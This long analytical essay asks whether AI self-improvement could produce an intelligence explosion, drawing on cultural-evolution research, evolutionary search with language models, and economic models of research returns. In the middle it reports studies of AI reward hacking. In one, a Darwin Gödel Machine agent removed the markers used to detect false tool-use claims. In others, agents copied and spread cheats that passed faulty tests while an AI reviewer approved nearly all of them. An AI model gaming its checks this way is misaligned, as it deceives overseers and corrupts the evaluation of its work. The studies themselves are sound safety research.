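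Long-run history does not show how strong a feedback loop driven by AI would be. In Kremer's model, each new person adds labour and has the same chance of making a discovery as everyone else, whereas copies of one AI system may all have the same ideas. The historical estimates of g describe people who mostly farmed, so they cannot be applied to AI systems in a data centre.

The steady growth of the past 150 years is no better as evidence against a future acceleration. Extra wealth did not automatically create extra inventors during that period, so the record cannot show what would happen if wealth began to do so again.

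## Do evolution and the spread of ideas produce lasting improvement?

The historical record shows that growth sped up for thousands of years, but it does not show that evolution among ideas was the cause. In the optimists' explanation, ideas and techniques evolve much as genes do: people copy them, alter them and keep the better versions. For this process to carry technology through a takeoff, four things must be true:

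1. Copying is accurate enough for improvements to survive.
2. Some of the new variants are useful.
3. Selection favours what is valuable, not just what is good at spreading.
4. The process keeps finding improvements and does not level off.

Chain letters meet the first two requirements. People copy them fairly accurately and sometimes change them in ways that make them spread better, but this makes nobody better off.

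### The dispute over memes

Memetics, the study of memes, took the comparison with genes most literally. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that one idea can closely resemble another, and even be caused by it, without being a copy. His example is a chain of people who each redraw the previous person's picture. A meaningless scribble soon changes beyond recognition, but a five-pointed star survives because each person recognises it and draws a star from memory, correcting the previous person's mistakes. People might also "correct" a useful change that looked like a mistake, which could hold back improvement. *The Trouble with Memes*, by the anthropologist Scott Atran, similarly argues that accurate copying is the exception in culture.

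In *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics*, Edmonds (2002) challenged the field to produce three results. The first was a conclusive case study of one cultural process. It had to identify a physical thing that people copied accurately many times over, and to link the success of some versions to measurable advantages. He suggested legal phrases, which lawyers copy exactly because a new wording might invite a new interpretation in court. The second was a testable theory of when a memetic explanation is better than an ordinary one. The third was a simulation in which imitation, and then evolution, emerged without the programmer building them in.

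The second challenge bears most directly on whether selection favours good ideas. Edmonds contrasts bus timetables with nursery rhymes, which may spread because they are easy to remember, whatever their other merits. People who want to catch a bus care whether the information is true, so they check the timetable instead of relying on a long chain of hearsay.

Memetics did not meet the challenges it faced. The *Journal of Memetics* published only 41 original studies in its eight years and closed for lack of good submissions, according to *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020). Chvaja thinks memeticists spent too much effort debating what memes are and whether they exist inside or outside the brain. Researchers in a rival field, gene-culture coevolution, left such questions open and tested predictions about how people learn from each other. In 2019 even Blackmore wondered whether memetics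 differed from the ordinary study of cultural evolution, and wrote that she "might as well give up on memetics" if it did not.

### How imperfect copying can build skill

Cultural evolution researchers have an answer to the problem of inaccurate copying. In a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of those. If N people share information, the average level of skill changes in each generation by:

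−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α is the typical loss from copying and β measures how much learners' results vary. Skill accumulates if the equation's second term is larger than its first. If α is four times β, a population needs about 31 people to keep improving. If the skill is harder to copy and α is eight times β, the population needs about 1,700. A population that falls below the threshold gradually loses the skill.

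Critics led by the philosopher Krist Vaesen replied that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, in which case population size would not matter. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answer in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people learn first from their parents and then from anyone visibly more successful. If only a tenth of learning comes from the most skilled person, change in the model is a tenth as fast, but the threshold stays the same.

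The model supports the claim that culture accumulates more strongly than it supports the hope for a takeoff. Population, N, appears as a logarithm, so each additional person helps less than the last. If α is four times β, increasing the population from a thousand to a million makes skill grow only about three times as fast. The accurate digital copying that Blackmore describes would lower α, but it does not help produce new improvements.

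### Experiments on group size

The best-known laboratory test is *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex and colleagues, 2013). According to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores, 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each first watched a video on how to make either an arrowhead (a simple tool) or a fishing net (a complex one). They then had 15 attempts at drawing the tools and could learn from their group. Larger groups were less likely to lose either skill and more likely to improve on what they had seen.

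Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. The disagreement is partly about what counts as doing better. In *Derex et al. reply* (2014), Derex's team estimated that a player acting alone would have an 80% chance of ending the game making only arrowheads. If players decided independently, both members of a pair would stop making nets 64% of the time, but all 16 members of a large group would do so only 3% of the time. A large group can therefore preserve a skill even if its members are no more skilled than those of a small group. Individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that larger groups are less likely to lose a skill, but weaker evidence that group size makes each member better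 at it.

Other experiments varied how many predecessors each learner could see. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) gave people partly finished puzzles from the previous "generation" of participants. Later generations solved more pieces when each person saw three puzzles, but not when each person saw only one. A review, *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, describes a similar result for tasks such as tying complex knots, where learning from five people worked much better than learning from one.

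In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had 543 students make paper planes over eight generations. When each student saw one earlier plane, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres between the first generation and the last. When students saw two or four planes, distance did not rise significantly. The larger groups had more variety and better planes to begin with, but their members copied less accurately. Students who worked alone and built eight planes each improved by 1.38 metres, so practice helped at least as much as copying.

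Fay and colleagues suggest that the experiments differ in how easily people could ignore bad examples. Players in Derex's game could choose one tool from a ranked list to look at, but the plane builders had to look at every plane, which may have been more than they could keep in mind. If that is right, a larger population helps only when its members have a good way to find the best ideas, so the third requirement matters as much as the first two.

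### Toolkits on islands and elsewhere

Researchers have used field studies to test whether larger societies had better tools. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups around the time of first contact with Europeans. They scored each tool by its number of working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a baited crab trap scored 16. Island groups with more people had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

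Ten cases is a small sample, and *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) disputes the result using data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania itself. A larger study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), supports it for farmers and herders. Across 40 groups, population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. But the pattern does not seem to hold for hunter-gatherers. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that the risk of running out of food predicts their toolkits better than population density does, and cites a tally in which more than two-thirds of all tests did not support the population-size hypothesis.

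Henrich and colleagues reply that many of those tests counted the wrong group of people. Their theory is about how many people share information, and a census of one band leaves out the neighbours it learns from. This is a fair point and may explain why isolated islands show the effect more clearly than continents do, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers rarely know who was in contact with whom. Even the Tasmanian case, which Kremer also used, is less clear than it looks. Fay and colleagues cite a review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on making stone tools, clothes and canoes, some of which were more complex than the bone tools.

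Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, changed the definition of complexity in the formal models and found that population mattered much less. *Complexity and technological evolution* found no dataset good enough to test the common belief that technology gets more complex over time. The evidence fits the modest claim that well-connected populations retain more know-how, but none of these studies measured whether know-how grows at an accelerating rate.

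### New technology from old parts

Inventors can also combine existing ideas, which allows much larger steps than copying with small errors. Doubling the number of components from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900. The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak simulated this process in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2006). Their program started with one elementary logic circuit and wired circuits together at random. If a combination performed a function on a list of useful ones, the program kept it as a building block for later combinations.

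In Arthur and Polak's simulation, some runs produced a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. The circuit has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and the number of possible functions for a circuit of that size is about 1 followed by 177,554 zeros, so random search would never have found the right one. The program succeeded because its list of target functions also included simpler adders, and each provided a part for the next. Without these simpler adders, the complicated circuits did not appear. The simulation shows that recombination can build complex technology, but Arthur and Polak had supplied the list of functions, whereas real inventors have to discover which functions are worth having.

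Patents show a similar pattern. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2015), by Hyejin Youn and colleagues, used the technology codes that the US patent office assigned to inventions from 1790 to 2010. New combinations of codes kept appearing at a steady rate relative to the number of patents, while new codes came to appear much more slowly. Invention could therefore continue for a long time without new kinds of components. But patent officials create the codes, so the slowdown may partly reflect how they classify inventions.

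Producing more combinations of ideas does not necessarily produce more good ones. Lee Fleming's *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (2001) measured the usefulness of patents by how often later patents cited them. Unfamiliar combinations were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more, so they produced more failures and more breakthroughs. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that people's capacity to develop and test possible ideas, rather than a shortage of ideas, may eventually limit growth. AI could raise that capacity, but only where it is practical to run a test many times.

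Contact between groups can also start a feedback loop. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* presents a mathematical model in which separate populations develop their own techniques and then exchange migrants. Combining the two sets of techniques produces inventions that neither population had, and some of these let the land support more people, who then invent more. This is similar to Kremer's mechanism, but with an added benefit from diversity, which copies of a single AI model might lack.

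### Where artificial life levels off

Researchers in artificial life build computer worlds in which programs reproduce, mutate and compete. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the field led to research on "open-endedness", which aims to reproduce biological evolution's endless production of new forms. These systems test the fourth requirement directly, because a computer can run them for very many generations.

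In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray put a self-copying program 80 instructions long into an artificial world called Tierra. Mutation soon produced parasites about half that length, which reproduced by using their neighbours' copying code. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, though Ray had programmed none of this. But after these early changes, Tierra's programs mostly got shorter and more efficient, and they never made a step comparable to the one from single cells to animals. In 1998 Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard compared two other artificial worlds with the fossil record. By their measure, new and lasting adaptations kept accumulating in the fossil record but not in the artificial worlds.

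A later system, Avida, shows one reason evolution gets stuck. Richard Lenski and colleagues (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, rewarded digital organisms for carrying out logical operations. The most complex operation, which checks whether two numbers match bit by bit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. Once a population can perform every rewarded operation, it gets no further reward for becoming more complex.

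These plateaus are evidence against the idea that copying, variation and selection are enough for endless progress. They are weaker evidence about technology, because the artificial worlds were tiny and their mutations were random, whereas engineers' design changes are not. People also develop new goals as their tools improve.

### Evolutionary search with language models

Most random changes to a computer program break it. Language models can propose changes that are much more likely to work, because they have learned from an enormous amount of human code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses a language model in place of random mutation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the model rewrites some of the better programs found so far and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. The best programs go into the next round.

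DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. It also made one of the operations used to train DeepMind's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. This is an example of AI improving the production of AI, but the improvement was small. If each round cut the remaining training time by 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve it.

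Others have since reproduced much of this. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses the same approach to improve bounds on how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. On such problems, a search stops improving either because it has found the best possible answer or because it is stuck, and the score alone does not show which.

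The evaluator is also hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve in their own fields. They spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve had largely automated the production of variants, but people still did much of the work of setting the criteria for selecting among them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies evolution to the AI agent itself. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. A coding agent edits its own code, such as its tools and how it plans its work, and the new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. Working agents go into an archive, from which the system picks parents for the next round. Keeping weaker agents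 is useful because some of them lead to better descendants.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on a benchmark of real software faults, and from 14% to 31% on another programming benchmark. Versions without the archive, or in which the agent doing the editing never changed, improved less. But the language model inside the agent stayed the same, which probably limits how much such a system can improve. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were also fixed, so the evolutionary process itself did not improve.

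Later systems try to remove these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants, not just its own score. This matters because, according to *What Improves, Who Drives It*, an agent that is better at its tasks is not necessarily better at producing improvements. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience, so a discovery in one line can help another. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that the Hyperagents system can edit the procedure that makes the changes, and has improved in more than one field. These are steps towards the feedback loop that an explosion needs, but a rise from 20% to 50% on one benchmark cannot show that the gains would stay large over many generations.

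Selection also caused a problem in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In one experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop claiming that they had used tools when they had not. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false claims, which defeated the purpose of the test.

### When the check is wrong

Such a trick does more damage if other agents adopt it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, with the design and predictions of each experiment fixed in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if its program passed the faulty test.

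When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' programs and see whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents wrote their own code instead of copying the cheat word for word, so an idea can evidently spread quickly among AI agents without the exact copying that memetics required. Sperber's star survives in a similar way, because each person knows how to draw one.

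An AI reviewer that checked the programs approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. One explanation is that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. Vaid also considers a simpler one, that agents find a working method in the record. Both may be true, since a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68% but did not stop it.

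Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and labelled none of the work as accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

Cheating did not always spread between AI agents. On a second problem used in the network experiments, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a deliberately broken test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so those experiments show how readily cheating spreads once it has started, not how often it would start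 in ordinary use.

The teams' results are still a problem for the hope that selection favours good ideas. The teams copied, varied and selected programs, but a faulty test led them to select the wrong ones. Heylighen's global brain could go wrong in the same way if it measured benefit badly, and faster copying would spread the error sooner.

Warnings from honest agents were much more effective before the record marked a cheat as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. However, the only full test of a business strategy or government policy may be to try it, and many others may copy it before the results are known.

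## Do research gains outrun rising difficulty?

Even if AI researchers have reliable tests and keep finding real improvements, progress accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research by more than rising difficulty slows it down. The returns to research, r, measure that balance, with progress accelerating when r is above 1 and slowing when it is below 1. Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, and several are so close to it that modest changes in the data would reverse the conclusion.

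### Where r comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that economists still use to describe how research turns into progress. Let A be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and L the amount of research labour:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff improves the technology by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster that percentage falls as the technology advances.

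Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

For growth to stay steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research labour therefore supports λ/β doublings of the technology, and that ratio is r:

r = λ / β

When the research workforce grows at a constant percentage rate, cumulative research effort doubles as often as the workforce does. The ratio therefore matches the earlier definition of r, the number of times output doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

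Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

rate of change of A = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power rule from the first section, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. The formula given with Forethought's toy model, p = 2 − 1/r, is the special case where λ = 1.

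The exponent p is what Ord and some others call r. It has the same threshold of 1 as the returns to research, but the two differ at other values. For instance, if λ is 1, returns of 3 give an exponent of 1.67.

### Two cases close to the threshold

In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so the whole infinite series of doublings takes about 15 times as long as the first. If λ is instead 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing down but never stops.

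If the first doubling takes one month, software improves on this schedule:

| Total improvement | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 7.5 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 11 months | 20 months | 3.5 years |
| About a billionfold (30 doublings) | 13 months | 30 months | 8 years |

The first thousandfold improvement takes less than twice as long in the slowing case as in the accelerating one. The two cases differ widely only later, and by then r would probably have fallen as software neared its limit. An r slightly below 1 is therefore little reassurance to someone worried about a dangerous burst of progress.

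The starting speed matters at least as much. If the first doubling took six months, the thousandfold improvement would take almost four years even with r at 1.2. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months. It guesses that the doubling time might fall to a month or two once AI can do all the research, because so many AI researchers could run at once. That speed-up would happen whatever the value of r.

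### How much harder research gets

The best-known evidence on rising difficulty is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the growth of a technology with the number of researchers working on it. In fields from farming to semiconductors, research effort rose while each researcher's contribution to growth fell. Thorstad's figure of an 18-fold rise in the research behind Moore's law comes from this paper. For the American economy as a whole, they calculated that research effort had to double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

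These findings are often cited as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but they imply very different values of r. Transistor counts doubled 21 or 22 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r for chips was around 5. At 2% annual growth, income per person doubles in 35 years, and research effort must double 2.7 times in that time, so r for the whole economy is only about 0.4. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but r for chips is far above the threshold.

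Research capacity can also grow in ways that the number of researchers doesn't reflect. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that shared methods and results save researchers from repeating each other's work.

### Forethought's estimates for software

Nobody can yet measure r with AI doing all the research. Forethought instead compares past growth in the efficiency of software with past growth in the human effort that produced it. Most of its estimates come from the research group Epoch AI:

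| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a common method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought considers the estimate for image recognition the most relevant to advanced AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training these systems doubled about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its 90% range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. The result favours acceleration, but the range also includes values that would mean a slowdown.

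The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. The typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives a ratio of about 4. But many of those programmers built payroll systems or websites and did no research on algorithms.

Forethought then adjusts the numbers for AI. Better training algorithms combine with other improvements, such as fine-tuning a model for a particular job after its main training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency measures mostly exclude, might raise it by up to another factor of two. These adjustments give a range of roughly 1 to 4. Forethought's range for fixed chips is lower, the 0.5 to 2 given earlier, because past researchers also had more computing power every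 year.

Each adjustment is sensible, but each is a guess large enough to make the difference between explosive progress and progress that fizzles out. Another weakness of the image data is that they measure the compute needed to train a system, not to run it. More efficient training doesn't directly let developers run more AI researchers on the same chips, though they can use it to train a more capable model.

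The value of r could also fall before AI can do all the research. Forethought therefore thinks an explosion is more likely if automation comes soon, while software still has a lot of room to improve. So people who expect human-level AI within a few years should give more weight to an explosion than people who expect it in several decades.

### Naam's estimate of the present loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that his own estimate needs better data.

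Naam credits the model to Cunningham and colleagues, who multiply three links in the loop:

strength of the loop = r × research gain per point × 6.5

The "research gain per point" is the proportional rise in effective research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the number of points models gain when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

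To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They assume that both tripled every year, so r is 1. For the loop to sustain itself, the research gain per point must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which is the 15% threshold from the first section. They calculated a gain of 9% from Anthropic staff's reports, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56. By that calculation, the loop would need less than a doubling in strength to sustain itself, rather than a 5- to 10-fold increase.

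Two inputs can account for a difference of that size. One is the yearly improvement in software. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected run from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for all the methods behind a modern system. The other is how much AI has raised research productivity. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, but technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Keeping the rest of the model unchanged, and assuming as Cunningham and colleagues do that AI gave little help in early 2025, these inputs give the following loop strengths:

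| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | AI raised productivity 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

A loop that must become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Several combinations in the table give a strength in that range, and one gives a loop that already sustains itself. The highest value is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and the tenfold estimate is an outlier. The lowest row may be too pessimistic, since it describes small models. As a simple check, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026. That is roughly 2.5-fold a year, which falls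 between these two extremes.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the research gain without surveying staff about their productivity. If a company spends its money efficiently, an input that takes 10% of the research budget should contribute about 10% of the effect of raising all inputs together. They multiply the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers by a number that compares the value of more capable AI with that of more copies. Estimates of that number in existing studies range from 0.15 to 0.3.

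If running AI researchers took 10% of the budget, this method would give a loop strength of about 0.1 to 0.2, the same gap that Naam reports. With r at 1, the share needed to pass the threshold would be about half the budget on the more favourable figure and all of it on the less favourable one. But almost no public data exist on the share, and it is changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

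Naam's result and Forethought's range are more compatible than they look. Forethought asks what would happen if AI did all the research. Research effort would then rise in proportion to software efficiency, and r alone would determine whether progress accelerated. Current data come from a loop in which people still do much of the work. The weakness of that loop is good evidence that AI cannot yet sustain acceleration, but much weaker evidence about a laboratory with no human bottleneck. Even in such a laboratory, the r of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use would put AI exactly at the threshold for acceleration.

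Two of the model's creators, writing for METR, call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One reason for caution is that the calculation of r assumes steady growth. A sudden increase in AI research labour breaks that assumption, because effort rises at once but the resulting discoveries come later.

The loop can also weaken after a promising start. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to build a model. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total becomes 1.8 times as efficient. If AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, the total reaches 1.98 times, and no further improvement to that process can take it past 2. A laboratory could measure strong self-improvement at the start of a spurt and wrongly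 conclude that it would last.

### Why more copies may not be enough

Jones's equation treats research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

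Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The model holds chips and human staff fixed. It also treats the tasks as complements, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for doing too little of another.

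If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do become the bottleneck. With Tadepalli's figure of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution, an AI that can do half the tasks can multiply research output by at most 5.9, however efficient it becomes. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, so the AI does less work on each.

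An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both kinds of progress:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here η is the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1% rise in the level of AI technology, μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only humans can do from the same rise, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The lower of the two returns determines whether growth eventually accelerates. In the model, AI must keep shrinking the human share of tasks fast enough, but it need not take over every task.

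Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs within their uncertainty. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, so capability is probably not what limits the loop.

Tadepalli's model casts doubt on Forethought's decision to raise its estimate of r to allow for new abilities. In the model, new abilities cannot compensate for slow gains in efficiency. If Tadepalli is right, a laboratory could keep producing models that score higher on benchmarks and do more kinds of research, and still run short of AI labour with a fixed stock of chips.

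The high capability estimate is uncertain. To produce it, Tadepalli converts METR's time horizon into a share of research tasks by assuming a particular pattern for the lengths of very long tasks. Most of the tasks METR measured are in software, and the difficulty of choosing a research direction may depend on something other than length. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, so the 49% is not a real-world forecast.

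The simulations show that the rate of efficiency progress is the most useful input to measure. Knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten, which helps explain why Ho and Whitfill called their article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

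### Weak loops that strengthen one another

Estimates based on a single company may miss help from outside it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes self-improvement with a reproduction number. This is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement, divided by the rise in difficulty that comes with it. It plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's reactor example.

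If each improvement at either of two rival laboratories leads to 0.7 of an equally valuable improvement at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. The importance of this effect, like Hanson's case for shared growth, depends on how freely improvements spread between companies.

Burtsev's model also shows why the speed of progress is poor evidence of whether a loop is self-sustaining. Hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, and a loop whose number has just passed 1 may accelerate too slowly at first for anyone to notice. The number can later fall back below 1 as an approach to AI runs out of easy improvements.

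Separate technologies can help each other, just as separate laboratories can. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models a network of research fields. Better software could help engineers design better chips, for example, and those chips could then run more software researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are stronger than the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

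Cunningham and colleagues use a version of this result in which the strengths of the loops add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, loops that run through spending on chips and data must add another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. An AI company can create such a loop without transforming the whole economy, since revenue from a better model pays for more computing power. But buying chips and building data centres takes longer than changing code.

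In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other fields leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. An r below 1 for software alone would therefore not rule out an explosion once chips and investment can grow too. But the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, so it doesn't predict when that will happen. The result still holds despite bottlenecks if AI automates the remaining tasks fast enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's requirement for capability.

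## Could computing power, experiments or waiting time stop the loop?

An r above 1 makes progress accelerate only if research effort grows as fast as the software improves. But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a training run takes time no matter how many researchers there are. The loop could therefore stall even if every discovery greatly improved the software.

### When thinking can replace computing power

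How much a shortage of chips matters depends on how easily thinking can replace them. The elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus applied to the whole economy, here describes two inputs to research: labour (L), meaning thinking by people or AI systems, and computing power for experiments (C). With equal weights on the two, the usual formula is:

research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

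The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is σ, and both inputs start at 1. If labour rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed, output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98, when σ is 0.5 (ρ = −1). It rises to (0.5 + 5)², or about 30, when σ is 2 (ρ = 0.5).

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times the labour | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
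| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | about 25,000 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between the inputs is below 1, they are complements, and even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could raise the pace of research only to a fixed maximum. Software would keep improving at first, but research at that maximum pace would produce slower and slower progress as ideas got harder to find.

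In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what an intelligence explosion would require if the stock of chips were fixed. If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as in the previous section. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the weight helps the loop, so r has to be above 2 if labour and compute have equal weights. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

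Even in the middle case, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power a weight of about two-thirds, which cuts the effective returns to research about threefold, to below 1.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

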